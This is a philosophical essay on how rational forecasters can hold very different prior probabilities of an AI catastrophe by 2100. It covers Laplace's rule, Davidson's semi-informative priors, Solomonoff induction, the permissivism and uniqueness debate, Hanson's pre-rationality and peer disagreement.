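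The philosopher Jon Williamson, in *Objective Bayesianism*, proposes three norms for a person's credences. They should obey the axioms of probability. If the evidence establishes that the objective chances lie in some range, her credences should lie in that range too. Within those limits, they should be as non-committal as possible, coming near 0 or 1 only where the other two norms require it. Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, say that conditional probabilities matter less on this view than in subjective Bayesianism, because new evidence changes the constraints and the person works out her credences again from the new constraints. Two people with very different pasts can therefore agree, provided they accept the same constraints.

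Suppose the evidence establishes only that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 25%. Williamson's norms give 25%, the least committal number in the range because it is closest to 50%. If the evidence establishes nothing about the chance, they give 50%. The burden of proof therefore falls on the sceptic, who may assign 0.1% only if the evidence establishes that the chance is no higher.

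The skeptical forecaster could reply that the norms treat every other claim without a precedent the same way. Considered alone, a permanent golden age brought about by AI before 2100 would also get 50%. Since catastrophe and a golden age can't both happen, giving each 50% leaves no probability for anything in between. Listing all three outcomes together gives each 1/3, but then the answer again depends on which outcomes are listed. He could also argue that the record of earlier technologies establishes a low chance of catastrophe. The concerned forecaster would deny that, and the norms include no test for when evidence has established something. Williamson himself rejects the common view among objective Bayesians that evidence always determines a single rational set of credences.

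### The rule of succession and the choice of record

Laplace's rule of succession starts from a record of past cases. It assumes that a catastrophe has the same unknown chance every year, and that before the first year every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years without a catastrophe, conditionalisation gives a catastrophe next year a probability of

1 / (n + 2).

This rule sets the prior at the share of years with a catastrophe, after adding to the record one imaginary year with a catastrophe and one without. In a seminar at FHI, an Oxford institute that studied risks to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord presented it as a simple way to get a prior for an unprecedented event.

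To find the chance of getting through the next m years safely, we multiply the chances for each year:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore m / (n + m + 1). The table applies the rule from 2026, with 74 years left until the end of 2100.

| Start of the record | Years without an AI catastrophe | Chance next year | Chance by 2100 |
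|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago, early in human history | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.04% |
| 1956, the founding of AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 51% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 94% |

The rule gives the concerned forecaster's 25% if the record starts in about 1805, early in the industrial revolution, and the sceptic's 0.1% if it starts about 74,000 years ago.

This is the reference class problem. A reference class is a set of cases that someone treats as similar to the one they want to predict. Next year will be a year of human history, a year with AI research and a year with widely used chatbots, and the rule doesn't determine which of these classes to use. A class can also contain cases other than years. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants thought of the arrivals of more intelligent species, while the sceptics thought of a world that usually changes slowly.

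AI could not have killed everyone before there were computers, so 200,000 safe years are almost no evidence about the risk from AI. Most of the years since 1956 also provide little evidence, because AI systems were far too weak to cause a catastrophe. The best reference class would contain only years with AI systems as capable as next year's. If next year's systems are more capable than any before them, that class is empty and the rule gives 1/2. In general, the more closely a class resembles the case in question, the fewer members it has. Choosing when to start the count requires a view about when AI became dangerous, which is part of what the forecasters disagree about.

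The historical record is also flawed as evidence about the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to examine it would find that humanity had survived, whether that risk had been high or low.

Even people who agree on the record can disagree about how quickly to learn from it. A prior named after Harold Jeffreys, which statisticians also call uninformative, adds half an imaginary catastrophe and half an imaginary safe year. Counting from 1956, it gives next year 0.7% instead of Laplace's 1.4%. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to develop a logic of probability, ended up with a whole family of such rules. For a yes-or-no event that has not yet happened in n trials, they give

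(λ / 2) / (n + λ),

where λ can be any positive number. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and setting it to 20 gives next year 11%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, critics regard any particular choice of λ as arbitrary, which undermines Carnap's claim that these are logical probabilities.

Laplace's rule also assigns zero probability to the claim that AI will never cause a catastrophe, which a sceptic might believe. However long the safe record, the chance of m more safe years tends to zero as m grows. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses this counterintuitive consequence for claims that something will always hold.

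### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair Laplace's rule for a related question, when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should have believed if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

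With no years yet observed, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, says that the rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events because it gives the first period 50%. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting in two-year steps lowers the ten-year figure to 83%, and counting in months raises it to 99%.

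*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for the dependence on units. For a record of n years with no events, it gives a chance of m / (n + m) of at least one event in the next m years, whether time is measured in years or months. But the result still depends on when the record starts. For 2026 to 2100, the chance is 51% if the record starts in 1956 and 95% if it starts in 2022.

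Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. If this chance is 1/N and the forecaster adds one imaginary success, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1 / (N + n). He looked for a sensible first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
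|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics | About 1/170 | Least |

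Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. Counting calendar years from 1956, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then averaged over rules that count years of researchers' work or increases in computing power instead, and started with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. This raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 to 8%, and plausible choices gave results from 1% to 18%.

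Davidson's method makes the start date matter much less. Under Laplace's rule, starting in 2000 instead of 1800 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%. He also considers starting in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. If every year counts equally, the chance falls to about 0.2%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so he gives an ancient year much less weight than a modern one.

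The result now depends mainly on the first-trial probability. A value of 1/50 gives 12%, and 1/3,000 gives 0.5%. Davidson admits that his arguments for particular values are fairly weak, that someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more, and that he set the weights in his average by intuition. He also leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. The output is a prior that people can update on that evidence.

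Davidson's formula can also give a probability of catastrophe, counting each year since 1956 as a trial. The concerned forecaster's 25% by 2100 corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/150, and the sceptic's 0.1% to about 1/74,000. The 70 safe years since 1956 would have reduced the concerned forecaster's yearly probability by about a third and the sceptic's by about a tenth of one percent. So the sceptic's number cannot rest mainly on those years, and he must have thought a catastrophe extremely unlikely before the record began.

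Reference classes help less here than they did for AGI. Davidson's most informative class includes eleven scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years, so it can show that a success rate is not tiny. No technology has yet caused human extinction, and a record with no cases can suggest an upper limit on the yearly chance but can't show that the chance is above 1 in 74,000 or any other number.

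### A universal prior from description length

Another family of rules gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam’s Razors*, imagines a machine that assembles shapes at random until it makes a fair die with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 faces. Indifference gives each kind of die 20%, but a die with more faces takes more coincidences to make. At its default strength, Bickel's correction makes each die's probability inversely proportional to its number of faces, so the four-sided die gets 37% and the twenty-sided one 7%. At twice that strength, the probabilities are 54% and 2%. Bickel argues for the default, but people who agree that simpler hypotheses are more likely could still disagree about how much more likely.

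In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a measure of simplicity that also seems to settle how strongly a prior should favor simplicity. He treated everything that anyone might observe as a string of 0s and 1s that a computer program could print. A program's description length is its number of bits. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits would be 2⁻ᴸ. Solomonoff's prior for a string is the chance that a random program prints it. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so strings with short descriptions get most of the probability. Supporters call the prior universal because it includes every pattern that a computer could generate.

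A program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Solomonoff's prior uses a universal machine, one that can imitate any other computer if it first receives a suitable translation program. Suppose machine U needs a c-bit translation program to imitate machine V. Then U needs at most L + c bits to print anything V can print with an L-bit program, so U gives it at least 2⁻ᶜ times as much probability as V does. The same holds in the other direction, though the translation program may have a different length. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states this result, the invariance theorem, for the priors themselves: the probability of any string on one universal machine lies between two fixed multiples of its probability on another.

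The theorem limits how far two such priors can differ, but the limit is too loose to bring the forecasters together. A universal machine is like a language for describing the world. Odds of 1:3 mean that a catastrophe takes 1.6 more bits to describe than a safe future in the concerned forecaster's language. Odds of 1:999 mean that it takes 10 more bits in the sceptic's language. A difference of 8.4 bits between the languages is therefore enough to account for the whole disagreement, and a single letter of computer text takes 8. Her language might have a short word for a machine that seeks power, while his might need a longer description. Translation programs between real programming languages are much longer than 8.4 bits, and a program of 1,000 bits would allow the odds to differ by a factor of about 10^301.

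*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that averaging over many models of the future need not reduce this effect, because a change of language can make a whole group of dangerous models simpler and a whole group of safe ones more complex. Suppose the dangerous models give catastrophe a 50% probability and the safe ones give it almost none. A forecaster who divides her credence equally between the groups gets 25%, while one who gives the dangerous group 0.2% gets 0.1%. A 9-bit change in the groups' relative complexity is enough to move from one forecast to the other.

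*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the prior by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short strings. If people start from a long string that contains all their scientific knowledge, their predictions should hardly depend on the machine. This is right when two people fix their machines first and then collect more and more data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the guarantee fails when the data come first, because for any given body of data, however large, there are machines whose probabilities for it differ by an arbitrarily large factor. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the forecasters, who already have the evidence available in 2026 and must choose how to describe it.

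One could require a natural machine, meaning one that nobody has designed to make catastrophe easy or hard to describe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a machine have a short translation program on some reference machine, but then one must choose the reference machine. Theorists usually accept only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. By that standard, the theory supports neither 25% nor 0.1%.

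Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. Suppose a computer program could learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer can generate. Someone could build a sequence by repeatedly adding whichever digit the program rates less likely to come next. A computer can generate that sequence, but the program would never learn to predict it. Prediction with Solomonoff's prior does succeed on all such sequences eventually, so no program can compute it. Sterkenburg adds that any computable rule for approximating the prior no longer succeeds on all of them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but concludes that they don't supply a universal starting point for science.

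Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the prior's success. The same set of priors can be defined without mentioning short programs, and they are guaranteed to learn because they give some weight to every pattern in a very broad class. Both forecasters already give some weight to catastrophe, which is a much weaker requirement than giving it a particular weight.

### The Principal Principle

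Most subjective Bayesians accept at least one rule beyond coherence. David Lewis named it the Principal Principle in 1980. If someone knows the objective chance of an event and has no inside information about how it turns out, her credence should equal that chance:

P(A | the chance of A is x) = x.

According to physics, the chance that a radium atom will decay within a year is about 0.04%, so anyone who knows this should have a credence of 0.04% that it will. Two people with very different priors must agree once they know the chance. If the two forecasters learned that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5%, she would have to lower her credence to 5% and he would have to raise his.

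Neither of them knows the chance. In that case, the principle makes each one's credence an average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

P(A) = Σ x × P(the chance of A is x).

The principle doesn't set how much weight each of them should give to each possible chance, so her 25% and his 0.1% both satisfy it. Her figure is higher because she gives more weight to high chances than he does.

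There may not yet be a definite probability of AI catastrophe to discover, because the outcome depends on decisions that companies and governments have still to make. If there is one, forecasters can't derive it from a well-tested theory, the way physicists can for the decay of radium, because no such theory of advanced AI exists. They could estimate it from how often similar cases have ended badly, but they would first have to agree on which cases are similar.

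## Whether rational people may start from different priors

None of the proposed rules gives everyone the same prior for AI catastrophe, but there might still be a single right answer that nobody knows how to calculate. Uniqueness is the claim that there always is one. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defines it as the claim that any body of evidence allows only one rational attitude towards any proposition. Permissivism, the denial of uniqueness, is the view that some evidence allows more than one. A permissivist can still reject many attitudes as irrational. She might accept both 25% and 0.1% as probabilities of AI catastrophe, for instance, and rule out Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

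Uniqueness is the view that every body of evidence allows exactly one rational credence in a given proposition. This includes having no evidence, so for people who conditionalise, uniqueness amounts to the strongest form of objective Bayesianism, on which there is only one rational initial prior.

The stronger, intrapersonal version of permissivism allows one person to rationally hold a probability of either 25% or 0.1% on the same evidence. The weaker, interpersonal version allows only that two people may differ. The concerned forecaster could then be rational at 25% and the sceptical one at 0.1%, although neither could rationally adopt the other's number. Something about the two forecasters other than their evidence has to explain why different numbers are rational for them. Permissivists usually appeal to factors including people's standards for judging evidence, their background beliefs,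 their practical stakes and how they weigh the virtues of a theory (Ye 2019).

### How much room the evidence leaves

Schoenfield's first reason for permissivism is that thoughtful people often study the same facts and disagree. The philosopher Gideon Rosen gives the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence, since even jurors who heard the same testimony have different life experiences. Schoenfield replies that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that every palaeontologist can read, and that irrelevant knowledge, such as the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, can't explain the disagreement.

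This reply is less convincing for AI catastrophe. A forecaster's years inside a government department or a software company may well be evidence about how institutions would handle a dangerous technology, and she could not put all of that experience into a report. Two forecasters who have read the same material may therefore still have different evidence.

Schoenfield's other reason is that uniqueness requires implausible precision. If enough sightings make it rational to believe that all ravens are black, uniqueness implies that the belief becomes rational at an exact number, perhaps 28. No general principle of good reasoning seems able to fix that number. Likewise, if 0.1% is the right credence in catastrophe, 0.11% is wrong, and it is hard to imagine why.

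Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) point out in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* that permissivists have a similar problem. If the evidence allows everything from 0.1% to 25%, something has to explain why it doesn't allow 26%, and the lower limit needs an explanation too. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* adds that permissivists have mostly collected examples and have no general account of which cases are permissive or how permissive they are. Nobody can tell from the examples alone whether a gap of 8.4 bits is within the limits.

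### White's pills

The philosopher Roger White began the current debate in 2005 with an argument that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count more than 80 papers on the subject since then. White's original example concerns believing or disbelieving a claim, but it also works for credences:

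1. Suppose that the evidence about AI permits a credence of 25% and also permits one of 0.1%.
2. Someone offers a forecaster two pills. One would give her a credence of 25% and the other a credence of 0.1%, so either would leave her with a credence that the evidence permits.
3. If she studies the evidence instead, she will also end up with a credence that it permits.
4. Since both methods lead to a rational credence, studying the evidence is no more likely to bring her close to the truth than picking a pill at random.
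5. But studying the evidence is obviously the better method, so the supposition must be false.

Schoenfield rejects the fourth step. On her view, a person's epistemic standards determine how she gets from evidence to beliefs, and she expects them to lead her towards the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are her prior, including her conditional probabilities. A pill that changed only her credence would probably leave her with a credence that conflicts with her standards. A pill that also changed her standards would look no better to her, because she would judge the new standards by her current ones.

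For example, the table gives the Brier score that each forecaster expects from each credence. Lower scores are better.

| | Expected score of 25% | Expected score of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| According to the concerned forecaster | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| According to the sceptical forecaster | 0.063 | 0.001 |

The concerned forecaster expects a random pill to score 0.219 on average, which is worse than the 0.188 she expects from her present credence. The sceptic also expects to do worse by taking one. So each can regard the other's credence as rational and still have a reason to refuse the pill.

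One can then ask why either of them should trust their own standards. Schoenfield answers that nobody can defend their most basic standards without using them, whether or not they believe in uniqueness. But she concedes that people who believe in uniqueness can reason that the ability that has led them to the truth elsewhere is probably working here too. Permissivists can't always do this, because they think that rationality alone doesn't pick out the standards that lead to the truth, and that people who end up with those standards are partly lucky.

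Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that Schoenfield's reply fails but thinks another reply based on standards can succeed. Brueckner and Bundy, in *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”*, reconstruct White's arguments and reject them. Thomas Kelly objects more narrowly that White has shown at most that one person can't have two rational options, which doesn't refute interpersonal permissivism. But *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* argues that the two versions differ little and that cases of one kind can be converted into cases of the other. If that is right, permissivists can't avoid White's pill argument by limiting permissivism to differences between people.

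### The argument from trust

Dogramaci and Horowitz offer an argument for uniqueness that directly concerns differences between people. They ask why people call each other's beliefs rational or irrational. The practice probably helps people form true beliefs, but promoting rationality is different from promoting reliability. Most of us would call a clairvoyant irrational if she had no reason to trust her visions, even if they were always correct. Consistency can't be the whole aim either, since we also criticise conspiracy theorists whose stories are consistent.

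Dogramaci and Horowitz argue that promoting rationality gets everyone to use the same reliable rules. If two people use the same rules, each can act as the other's "epistemic surrogate", reporting the conclusion the other would have reached with the same evidence. They can then divide up the work of gathering evidence and reasoning about it. A minister with no time to read the research on AI could take a rational adviser's 25% estimate as the number she would have reached herself. If rational advisers can use different rules, she also has to find out which rules this one uses. Dogramaci and Horowitz conclude that uniqueness best explains why promoting rationality is so useful.

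*Deferring to rationality* (2020) describes a related argument. Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden gave one version, and Ben Levinstein gave another. The argument starts from the rule that people should defer to rationality. If rationality permits several credences, the rule is sometimes impossible to follow, which is supposed to show that rationality can't be permissive.

Schoenfield's paper probably has the best answer to both arguments. She imagines an atheist who thinks theism is equally rational. The atheist accepts that her priest neighbour knows more about the Bible, but she won't defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because he weighs evidence differently. On this view, people should defer only to rational, better-informed people whose standards are similar to their own. David Thorstad also tries to answer the two arguments in *Permissive metaepistemology*, where he develops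 two permissivist accounts of what judgements of rationality are for.

Dogramaci and Horowitz anticipate a permissivist who trusts only people who share her standards. They object that she has to keep track of both who is rational and who shares her standards, and that she has no reason to care whether outsiders are rational. But the sceptical forecaster does have a reason, since she can rely on a rational opponent to report a test result accurately, do the arithmetic correctly and notice a hole in an argument, even if he doesn't adopt her 25%. Uniqueness wouldn't save the minister much work either, since she would still have to find out which of her advisers had used the right rules, with no record of past AI catastrophes to help her. The argument from trust gives people a good reason to want shared standards, but it doesn't show that other standards are irrational.

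### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Aumann's theorem applies only to people with a common prior, so those who want to keep disagreeing can say that their priors differ. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to counter this reply by asking where the priors came from. His 2018 blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives an example. If you learned that someone had just used a brain probe to change your prior at random, you would probably want to change it back, which suggests that some origins discredit a prior.

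The usual models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, so no agent in them can wonder which prior she might have had instead. Hanson builds a larger model that allows this.

He first lists every combination of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to people. Each person then gets a pre-prior, a probability distribution over those combinations. It represents what she would believe about the world, and about who will receive which prior, before learning anything about either. Different people may have different pre-priors.

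Next, Hanson imposes a condition called pre-rationality. A person's prior must be what she would get by conditionalising her pre-prior on the fact that everyone received the priors they did. If q is the concerned forecaster's pre-prior, p₁ is her prior and p₂ is the sceptic's, then for any event E

q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E).

The right-hand side doesn't contain p₂, so once her own prior is given, the sceptic's prior is irrelevant under her pre-prior to whether E happens. Her own prior is relevant, because the condition applies to every prior she might have received. She must believe that she would have been given a higher prior for E only in circumstances that made E more likely.

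Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To be pre-rational, each must believe that the process behind his own prior was sensitive to the size of the universe and that the process behind his colleague's was not, except to the extent that the colleague's prior varied with his own.

### A coin toss that assigns two priors

Suppose the two forecasters discover that a coin toss determined their priors. It landed heads, so she got 25% and he got 0.1%. If it had landed tails, they would have got each other's numbers. Both accept that the toss had nothing to do with AI.

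Pre-rationality requires her pre-prior to give catastrophe a probability of 25% if the coin lands heads and 0.1% if it lands tails. But if she believes the toss has nothing to do with AI, her pre-prior must give the same probability either way. She can meet the requirement only by giving up that belief.

| | Heads: her prior is 25% | Tails: her prior is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
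| No catastrophe | 0.375 | 0.4995 |

In this table, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.1255, of which heads accounts for 0.125. She would therefore have to believe that, if a catastrophe is coming, the coin was 99.6% likely to land heads and make her the worried one. By the same calculation, the sceptic would have to believe that, if a catastrophe is coming, the coin was 99.6% likely to land tails, because tails would have made him the worried one. Neither could seriously believe that a coin toss is so closely tied to whether a catastrophe is coming.

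The same reasoning covers any process that could have swapped their priors. If she thinks E would have been just as likely after a swap, pre-rationality requires both priors to give E the same probability. So people who agree that the process treated them alike and was unrelated to an event can't rationally keep different priors about it. If their priors differ, they must disagree about where the priors came from, which is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title.

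Hanson thinks such disputes are usually hard to sustain. Under the ordinary rules of genetic inheritance, whether a woman gets a gene for optimism doesn't depend on whether optimism is appropriate, and her genes are no more likely than her sister's to lead to accurate beliefs. Children also pick up attitudes from the adults around them, and standard theories of culture give little reason to think that some children are much better than others at choosing the accurate ones. One child might learn more than another from the same surroundings, but Hanson counts that as a difference in information, not priors.

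His argument doesn't determine which prior the two forecasters should share. If they both ignored the coin, she might move to 10% and he might move to 1%, because the argument doesn't require their pre-priors to match. They would then have to ask whether chance could also have swapped those two numbers.

### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai, who has written about Hanson's paper, describes a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to set the robot's prior probability that other coins will land heads. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski's version, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, uses 2/3 and 1/3 as the two possible priors. The robot knows how it got its prior, but it can keep that prior without breaking any law of probability. To be pre-rational, it would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about other coins. Dai objects that Hanson's condition requires people to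 believe that a rational process created them, which is often false.

Hanson denied that his condition implies this, but the mathematics gives Dai some support. A forecaster might say, "If I had grown up in a doomsday cult, I would have been certain of catastrophe, and I would have been wrong." This is sensible, but it violates the condition because it describes a prior she might have had that would not have tracked the truth. On Demski's more charitable reading of Hanson, people should first use what they know about their origins to remove the influences they consider irrelevant, and only then treat what is left of their prior as sound. This version doesn't require the forecaster to treat the prior she would have had in the cult as sound.

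Even so, it is not clear why the robot should make the correction. One argument, from the comments on Demski's post, is that random differences between priors make them less accurate. Suppose the concerned forecaster could choose a policy before the coin toss. She could accept whichever number the coin assigns, or adopt 12.55%, halfway between the two possible numbers, regardless of how the coin lands. If there is a catastrophe, the coin's number has an average Brier score of 0.780 and 12.55% scores 0.765. If there isn't, the scores are 0.031 and 0.016. The halfway number has the lower, and so better, score in both cases, so she can tell it is the better policy without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

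However, once the coin has landed and her credence is 25%, she expects 25% to score 0.188 and 12.55% to score 0.203. By her present standards, the correction would make her less accurate. The robot, likewise, could agree that the programmer should never have tossed the coin and still see no advantage in undoing the result.

Demski nevertheless thinks there is something wrong with the robot. He compares it with a robot whose memory is sometimes altered by cosmic rays. A designer could build such a robot to repair its beliefs whenever it finds evidence of damage. This suggests that pre-rationality applies to someone whose prior already treats certain influences as damage. Most people seem to see the influence of a brain probe that way, but they may not all see the influence of their temperament that way.

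Dai also complains that Hanson doesn't explain how someone who isn't pre-rational should become so. Hanson replies that finding a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point is too hard, and that researchers make progress by collecting one constraint at a time. Demski accepts that a new constraint need not come with a method, but thinks that continued failure to find a method would count against the constraint.

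Demski also doubts that the condition has anything to constrain. No actual person has a pre-prior, since nobody was ever waiting to learn which prior she would get. Gul made a similar objection to Harsanyi's common priors. If the pre-prior is only a device for describing someone's beliefs, she may not care that her prior conflicts with it. But part of the argument about the coin works without a pre-prior. The forecaster has a credence of 25%, believes that a coin is the only reason it isn't 0.1%, and believes that the coin was irrelevant. She holds all three attitudes now, and they fit together badly even if she never had a pre-prior.

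The last objection is that no prior can be justified without assuming something. According to Demski, Yudkowsky holds that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. A person shouldn't give up her prior merely because some bias helped to produce it, since no one's outlook comes entirely from an unbiased process. This is a good reply to someone who demands a prior with a perfect history, but it is weaker against a demand to remove one particular influence, because she can use the rest of her beliefs to judge that influence. Even without a neutral starting point, she can know that coins can't predict the future of AI.

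### When a belief's origin should lower confidence

AI researchers might find that their views correlate with their training, colleagues or temperament. Whether that should worry them depends partly on whether permissivism is true. Schoenfield begins with an easier case. A student solves a logic problem, then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to drug her coffee, and that people on the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. She should clearly become less confident. She can't dismiss the worry by rechecking her answer, because the drug may have impaired the reasoning she would use.

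Two things could explain why a person should lower her confidence in an answer: it may well be irrational, or it may well be false. Schoenfield argues that permissivists can accept only the first as a general reason to lower confidence. Suppose someone thinks alone in a cave about whether God exists, with nobody to influence him and evidence that permits either answer. Before he starts, he has no reason to expect that the answer he reaches will be true. If that were enough to undermine his conclusion, nobody could hold a belief in a permissive case, and permissivism would be false.

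So for Schoenfield, finding out that a belief came from an irrelevant influence should worry a person if the influence may have made her reason badly. If it merely gave her one set of rational standards instead of another, she may keep the belief. Her example is someone who believes in God because of the religious community she grew up in. (Schoenfield assumes, without arguing for it, that the evidence permits either belief.)

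She is less sure about influences that come later in life. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would have rejected it had he studied at Harvard. An adult student already has standards, and a new belief may conflict with them without the student noticing. Childhood beliefs are more likely to fit the rest of a person's outlook because they helped form it. By this reasoning, a researcher who became alarmed about AI at thirty, after joining a group of alarmed people, has more reason to re-examine her view than one whose view reflects lifelong caution.

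Hanson's argument is strongest when the caution is lifelong. If the cautious researcher accepts that her caution came from her genes, and that her genes carry no information about AI, pre-rationality requires her to discount it. Schoenfield would let her keep it as long as the resulting credence is rational. Schoenfield also accepts that a permissivist should refuse a pill that would change her standards, but needn't worry if she discovers that she took one long ago. Likewise, the forecaster had a reason to avoid the coin toss's influence beforehand but, by her new standards, no reason to undo it afterwards.

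Suppose a fellowship in AI safety chooses its members by lottery, and that two years later the typical fellow gives catastrophe a probability of 25%, while the typical unlucky applicant gives it 5% (the example is invented). If both groups are large, the lottery rules out the explanation that the fellows were more worried to begin with. What each group should do depends on how the fellowship changed its members:

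- If the fellows learned facts or arguments that the others haven't heard, they should share them, and the others should probably become more worried.
- If the fellows gave in to social pressure or read only one side, their reasoning may have gone wrong, and they should become less confident.
- If the fellows picked up another rational way of weighing the same evidence, Schoenfield would let both groups keep their views. Hanson would not, because everyone agrees that the lottery was unrelated to the danger from AI.

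The organisers could distinguish the first explanation from the other two by giving the unlucky applicants everything the fellows had read and heard. If the applicants' estimates rose to 25%, the difference was mostly due to information.

Real researchers mostly choose their own training and colleagues, so their backgrounds are weaker evidence about what caused their views. They may also disagree about what a background shows. The sceptical forecaster might say that years of studying AI safety have taught the concerned one to see danger everywhere, and she might answer that years of answering short-range questions have taught him to expect little change. But a background has misled someone only if their estimate of the danger is wrong. To use either explanation against the other person, one must already have a view about how dangerous AI is, so exchanging these explanations only restates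 the dispute. By contrast, people can agree that a lottery or a gene has no connection with the danger before they agree about how great the danger is.

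## How to weigh and combine other people's probabilities

The concerned forecaster knows that a careful, well-informed person gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, and the sceptical forecaster knows that another gives it 25%. Neither can prove that the other's background has misled them, but each still has to decide how far to move. For a Bayesian, another person's credence is evidence like any other. With C for catastrophe, the concerned forecaster should respond to the sceptic's 0.1% as follows:

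her new odds = her old odds × P(he says 0.1% | C) / P(he says 0.1% | not C).

The last fraction is the Bayes factor of his opinion. If she thinks he would say 0.1% whatever the truth was, the factor is 1 and she stays at 25%. If she defers to him completely, the factor is 1/333 and she moves to 0.1%. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives the example of adopting a weather forecaster's 60% chance of rain. If Elga had secretly seeded the clouds, he would instead adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding. He thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, since nobody would believe even a good forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants.

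Few people could do the full calculation. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that a person would need to assign a credence in advance to every number that every other person might report. With two other people, four possible outcomes and credences in steps of 10%, there are more than 300,000 combinations. Philosophers have therefore looked for simpler rules.

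### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. He works out in his head that each share is $43, and his friend gets $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right half the time. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that both should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

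This applies the equal weight view, which holds that you should give an epistemic peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Elga counts someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be right if you disagree about it. In his defense of the view, you and a peer disagree about who won 100 close horse races, and each time you are 70% confident that you saw correctly. You would then expect to have been right about 70 times and your peer about 30, so you would conclude that you are the better judge without checking any results. Elga considers this absurd.

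The view allows for differences that come up during the disagreement. If one diner got $28 for a modest meal and the other got $280, the first could reasonably favour her own answer, because she would have said beforehand that a friend with an absurd answer had probably made the mistake. She should use the probability she would have given that before doing the sum, had she known the circumstances.

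Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose this evidence supports a credence of 20%, and one person correctly says 20% while the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but both people misread it and say 70% and 90%. They settle on 80%, which is the rational credence according to the equal weight view.

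On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, people should consider the original evidence together with everyone's reactions to it. In the first case, both should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%. The person who read the evidence correctly still has to adjust her probability, because she can't be certain that she did. Kelly compares her to a mathematician who should become less confident in a valid proof when every colleague independently rejects it.

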